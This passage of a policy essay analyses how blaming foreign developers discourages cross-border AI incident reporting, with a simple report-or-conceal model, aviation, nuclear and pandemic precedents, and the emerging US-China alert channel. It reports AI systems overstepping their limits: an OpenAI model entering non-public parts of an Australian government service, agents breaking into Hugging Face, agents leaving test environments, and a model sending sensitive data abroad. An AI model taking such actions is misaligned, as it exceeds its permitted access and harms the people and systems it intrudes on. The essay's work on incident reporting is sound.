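Rivalry matters most when the objection is to the developer's government. A useful test is to compare responses to the same objection when the country differs. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Meta could not change that law, just as TikTok could not change China's, yet Europe did not ban Facebook, even from officials' phones. President Biden placed new limits on surveillance in 2022, and the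 European Commission approved a replacement arrangement the next year. Friendly governments could negotiate a solution that neither company could have offered, but nobody seriously expected Beijing to agree to one for TikTok.

India also treated Chinese and American companies differently. It had banned the Chinese apps without waiting for them to fix anything, but when Grok began producing sexual images, India gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about them, and X took down thousands of posts. The harms were very different, which limits the comparison.

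If rivalry is behind the lasting restrictions, American products should face them too where relations with Washington are bad or getting worse. Two decisions from January 2026 show signs of this, though neither was a response to an AI incident. Chinese authorities reportedly told domestic companies to stop using security software from a number of American and Israeli firms. France, an American ally, said its officials would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027, citing the need for digital sovereignty.

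## What does foreign blame do to shared reporting of AI incidents?

A developer often learns of an AI incident before anyone else, and sometimes nobody else would find out. If a foreign developer expects a report to get its model banned, it has a reason to keep quiet, and so does its government. If they do, the country that might have banned the model gets no warning, and neither do other developers whose models have the same weakness.

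Foreign blame has been a practical problem for shared reporting since September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each country would be disclosing incidents to a rival that already restricts some of its technology.

### When it pays to keep quiet

Suppose a developer learns from its logs that someone used its model to break into a bank in another country. The bank knows about the theft but not which model the thief used. The developer can report what it knows or conceal it.

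Reporting brings help worth B, such as evidence from the bank's investigators. It also leads the bank's government to exclude the developer with probability p, at a cost of L. Concealment fails with probability q. The developer then loses L anyway, plus C for the cover-up, through fines or lost customers. If it cares only about its expected gain, it reports when

B − pL > −q(L + C)

As an illustration, with invented numbers, let B = 2, L = 20, q = 0.2 and C = 5.

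| Chance that a report leads to exclusion | Reporting | Concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −8 | −0.2 × 25 = −5 | Conceal |
| p = 0.3 | 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4 | −0.2 × 25 = −5 | Report |

Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of exclusion below which the developer reports:

p < q + (B + qC) / L

In the example, this is 0.35. As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so help and fines hardly matter to a company that could lose a whole national market. Such a company mostly compares p, the chance that admitting the incident leads to a ban, with q, the chance that hiding it leads to exposure.

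At p = 0.5, a government could get a report by raising the penalty for a cover-up from 5 to more than 20, or the chance of detection from 0.2 to just over 0.32. A milder response that cost the developer less than 10 would also work.

A government rarely excludes its own developers, so p is close to zero for them and reporting is usually the better choice, unless they fear lawsuits. If foreign blame raises p for foreign developers, a country will hear about domestic incidents from the developers and about foreign ones from journalists and security companies. The foreign incidents will then look as if they were covered up, as some will have been, and the next foreign developer to report an incident will face more suspicion.

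The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which both favour reporting. A company known for candour may be trusted more after its next incident, and two governments that exchange warnings every month can each stop sharing if the other does. Other omissions favour concealment. The model assumes that exposure always leads to exclusion, but a government may do nothing. B also counts only the help the developer receives, although most of the value of a warning may go to other companies.

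The American order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies did not depend on an incident, so DeepSeek could not have avoided it by staying silent about one. A developer already under such an order risks only its remaining customers by reporting an incident, but it also has little reason to expect any credit for doing so.

### Air accidents and the maker's country

International aviation rules give the country that made an aircraft a formal role in investigating its crash. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must notify the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft, and the airline's home country. Each can send a representative to examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent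 further accidents, and any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate.

American investigators therefore took part in Ethiopia's investigation of the March 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the model's second crash in five months. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis rather than to the United States. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the American and French agencies both publicly objected that the report included too little about the pilots' performance. Loyalty to Boeing is a less likely explanation for the French objection than for the American one, because Boeing's main competitor is based in France.

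Governments still excluded the product despite the no-blame rule. China grounded the 737 MAX within a day of the crash, many others followed, and the United States did so two days after China. But the groundings applied to one type of aircraft with a suspected fault, and Boeing's other planes kept flying. An AI equivalent would suspend a particular model until its developer had fixed it, which would cost the developer much less than losing the market.

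Aviation's experience doesn't carry over well to AI, because nobody can hide an airliner crash, so q is close to one, whereas a developer may be the only party that knows about a near miss in its own laboratory. Even in aviation, governments can withhold findings when a case is sensitive. In 2025 China's aviation regulator refused to release information about its investigation of a 2022 crash that killed 132 people, saying that disclosure could endanger national security.

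### The treaty after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country that has an accident to immediately notify any others that the release could affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and state where and when it happened. Each country must also name a contact point. A companion treaty on emergency assistance, adopted the same day, makes it easier to get help, which is B in the model.

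The treaty has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and the country where the accident happens makes the first judgement about whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants had released it. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so Russia could also have argued that the treaty did not apply.

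The Europeans at least knew something had happened. Nobody has a detector that can pick up a misbehaving AI model from across a border, although security companies and cloud providers sometimes see traces of its activity.

The Chernobyl inquiry also shows that joint investigators can settle on the wrong cause when they depend on the responsible country for evidence. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a surprisingly detailed account that mainly blamed the plant's operators, and an IAEA advisory group largely accepted it. In 1992 the group revised its conclusions and gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design, which the Soviet account had played down.

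### South Africa and the Omicron travel bans

The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The current version, which countries agreed on after China concealed the early spread of SARS, also lets the WHO follow up reports from unofficial sources. Countries are supposed to avoid travel restrictions stricter than the health risk requires, but if they impose such restrictions anyway, the WHO can only ask them to reconsider.

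On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Britain stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours two days later, and the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries the following week. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The bans restricted travel from the country that reported it, although the variant was already present elsewhere.

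South African scientists kept reporting new variants, announcing two more in April 2022. Scientists gain professionally from publishing, and a national laboratory does not bear the tourist industry's losses, so the people who decide whether to report may have different incentives from their country as a whole. Staff at an AI company have a weaker incentive to report an incident, because their own employer would lose sales.

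### Do penalties reduce reporting?

The best evidence comes from meningitis reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Fewer countries then reported meningitis, and the fall was clearest among those that had previously reported few cases. After 1996, when a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, more reports came from countries that had not reported any before.

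That is roughly what the model predicts when L rises and then B rises. The researchers couldn't observe outbreaks that nobody reported, so some of the changes may reflect the disease itself or better laboratories. But those factors less easily explain why the two shifts went in opposite directions at the expected times.

Results from aviation are larger but harder to interpret. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. The country's air traffic service received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. The new system also made reporting compulsory and covered more kinds of event, so not all of the increase can be attributed to immunity.

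In the United States, pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have instead reported to NASA, which removes names before passing on the lessons. The FAA usually waives its penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

None of this research examined AI developers or bans on foreign products, but it makes it likely that reporting responds to incentives. Help seems to matter as well as punishment. No one has tested the model's prediction that help hardly matters when the loss is huge.

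### The American and Chinese channel

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed the hotline soon after officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting was their last official AI dialogue until 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks in May 2026.

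On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

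The governments announced the channel at the end of that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China to "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference may be only stylistic, but if American officials come to use "SI" for only the most advanced models, they might not count a theft carried out with an older, freely downloadable model as an SI incident.

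The agreement left the working details open. A week later, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In a speech on 10 November, he described a channel through which each country could promptly warn the other when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident (summarised in EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week after that, the public material still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do on receiving an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

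Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as planned for November. It added that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, and argued that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

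Chinese commentary has been more specific about what is missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on a person involved in the negotiations. It listed the missing details as which events countries must report, the deadline, the information they must share and the consequences of failing to report. In the model, such consequences would raise C. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, Wang (2026) thought the main dispute was over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. China does not want the United States to set that threshold alone.

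Wang also retold a near miss that would have been awkward to report honestly. CNN reported that in spring 2026, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding operation before a senior analyst stopped the operation. The Pentagon would not comment. To report this through the channel, American officials would have had to tell China that they had almost boarded one of its ships because of a chatbot's mistake. The embarrassment alone was a reason to stay silent, with no fear of a ban involved.

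Sometimes a foreign country learns of an AI incident before the country it affects. According to Brown, Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and he thought this had made Beijing take the risks more seriously. In such a case the United States would have to warn China, so China would have good reason to want a channel for these warnings.

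A channel can also fail when relations are bad. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

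### Reporting laws and formats

Outside that channel, almost all formal reporting runs from companies to regulators.

Under one of the EU AI Act's two incident-reporting duties, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

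Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report an incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. They normally have at most 15 days after linking the system to the harm, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In practice, this duty won't apply until the rules on high-risk systems do. The July 2026 amendments postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

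California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an escape that only damages another company's systems may not qualify unless it fits another category. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports.

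The OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents, from the paper by Perset, Aranda and Rispal, is a voluntary template. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare incidents even if their laws differ.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | What crosses a border | Could a report be used to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese channel | Either government | The other government | A warning, with contents still undecided | No published rule against it |
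| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office | National authorities in the EU may receive it | Yes |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | Authorities where the incident occurred | They must inform the Commission | Yes, and they can withdraw the product |
| California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing automatic, though the state may inform the federal government | Yes |
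| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the financial regulator | Nothing automatic | Yes |
| OECD format | Anyone who adopts it | Whoever collects the reports | Comparable records, if countries share them | Depends on national law |

These laws also punish failure to report, which raises C. None of them guarantees that a foreign developer that reports candidly will keep its access to the market. A Chinese developer that reported an incident to California would have to assume that the federal agencies with the power to exclude it could also read the report.

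Companies also warn one another. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but no Chinese developer was a member. Stanciuc mentions a Nikkei report that American officials wanted to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. Warnings between companies might be easier to give than official ones, as long as the recipient doesn't have to pass them to its government.

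### Keeping warnings apart from enforcement

CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, already stops regulators from using a company's own report to punish it. The same protection would help AI developers, but it would not prevent bans. A government can exclude a supplier as a risk without finding that it broke any law, so protection from fines would not change p or L.

The government might encourage reporting by promising to give a developer that reports promptly a fixed time to repair the fault, restrict only the affected model in the meantime, and treat any domestic model with the same fault in the same way. If this promise lowered p from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example, the developer would report. A promise never to act on a warning would not be credible, and it would be irresponsible if the danger was serious.

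The person making the promise must also be able to keep it. Bessent leads the talks for the United States, but the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the Federal Communications Commission each have their own powers to exclude foreign technology, and Congress can pass a ban at any time. An executive order could bind some of these officials for a while, but a statute would be more convincing to a Chinese company that had watched what happened to TikTok.

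### Recording every model and tool

The attacker in the Korean bank attacks used tools from at least five makers in two countries. On an incident form with only one box for "AI system", whoever filled it in would have had to choose which country to blame. A better form would list every model and tool, what each one did, who hosted it, and whether the attacker used an online service or a downloaded copy. It would also record how investigators established these details, since attackers delete logs and disguise their tools.

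A full list spreads the blame, which should reduce p for each developer. It also provides the evidence needed to tell whether a domestic model had the same weakness. But it puts more companies' names in each report, including some that contributed almost nothing to the incident. A developer could appear in a hundred reports simply because its model is popular, so anyone comparing companies would need to know how widely people use each model.

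### Agreeing on the facts before assigning blame

Evidence about an AI incident is often spread across several countries. The victim has records of the intrusion, the developer may have the attacker's account and prompts, and a cloud company somewhere else may own the server. A joint technical inquiry could bring this evidence together. As in aviation accident investigations, the developer's country could examine the evidence and attach its objections to the report, but could not veto it.

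The inquiry would need a short deadline. Aviation investigators aim for a preliminary report within 30 days but often take years to finish, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model. Warnings can't wait for the inquiry, so governments could immediately share how the attack works and how to stop it, and leave out who was at fault until investigators had agreed on what happened. The press would still name a culprit on the first day, but officials would have a reason not to confirm it.

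Chernobyl is a reason to insist on evidence from outside the developer's country as well. A joint finding based only on the developer's logs could lend authority to a false account. The United States has also weakened its ability to contribute to joint findings by not replacing the Cyber Safety Review Board.

### The same duties at home

The United States has asked China to share warnings, but no federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents. If an American model escaped from a test and reached a Chinese network, Washington might find out only if the developer volunteered the information. China could reasonably doubt that it would get as many warnings as it gave. Requiring every developer that operates in the United States to report incidents would help reduce that doubt, and would also keep the requirement from looking like a burden aimed at foreigners.

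Domestic developers also have reasons not to report incidents. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in itself, and California sued the company four months later. Under the model, announcing it still seems sensible, because Hugging Face might have exposed the attack anyway and the risk of losing government contracts was evidently low. But after seeing that lawsuit, a developer whose agents had broken into a company less likely to notice might stay silent.

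OpenAI has disclosed at least one incident that crossed a border. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Neither the channel between the US and China nor the EU's rules would have covered this incident between allies. Much of the reporting between friendly countries therefore still depends on what companies choose to disclose.

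### Objections to shared reporting

A government could send a false report to embarrass a rival or to get a competitor's model suspended. Honest false alarms may be more common and could be more dangerous. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without agreed criteria one country could misread a technical failure as an attack. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends establishing a way to define urgent safety concerns. A government that sends a report should also state how confident it is, which governments rarely do when they accuse each other of hacking, and should be able to correct a mistake without penalty. These measures would not stop a government determined to lie, but they would leave a record that the other side could check.

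Intelligence gathering is harder to deal with because some Americans see it as a benefit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, and will share less as a result. Americans have similar worries about China, which since 2021 has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their software products to the government within 48 hours. In 2022, Microsoft said this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers. China also suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months after the company told an American software foundation about a serious flaw without promptly telling the government. A Chinese developer that warned a foreign victim first might expect the same treatment.

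One answer is to share less at first. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests starting with exchanges of information that require little from either side before moving on to closer technical cooperation. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For example, a warning that a certain kind of prompt makes agents leave their test environment is useful even without the model's weights or training methods. But sometimes the useful detail is also what an attacker would want, and then the developer has to fix its own model before telling anyone else.

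R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* raises a different worry, that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. R Street supports crisis channels, so its argument is mostly about how far talks should go. A duty to report incidents doesn't limit what a company can build, but it costs money and creates records that a future regulator could use to justify limits. Companies that fear regulation therefore have some reason to oppose it.

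Aviation shows how a system without blame can avoid most of the last objection, that it would shelter negligent developers. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX, although the accident investigations assigned no liability. NASA's reporting scheme gives pilots no protection for crimes or deliberate violations. AI rules could likewise protect the report itself and leave prosecutors free to find the same facts elsewhere. That would weaken the incentive to report, since prosecutors could use a good report to work out where to look. A government that wants both candour and punishment will therefore have to accept somewhat less of each.
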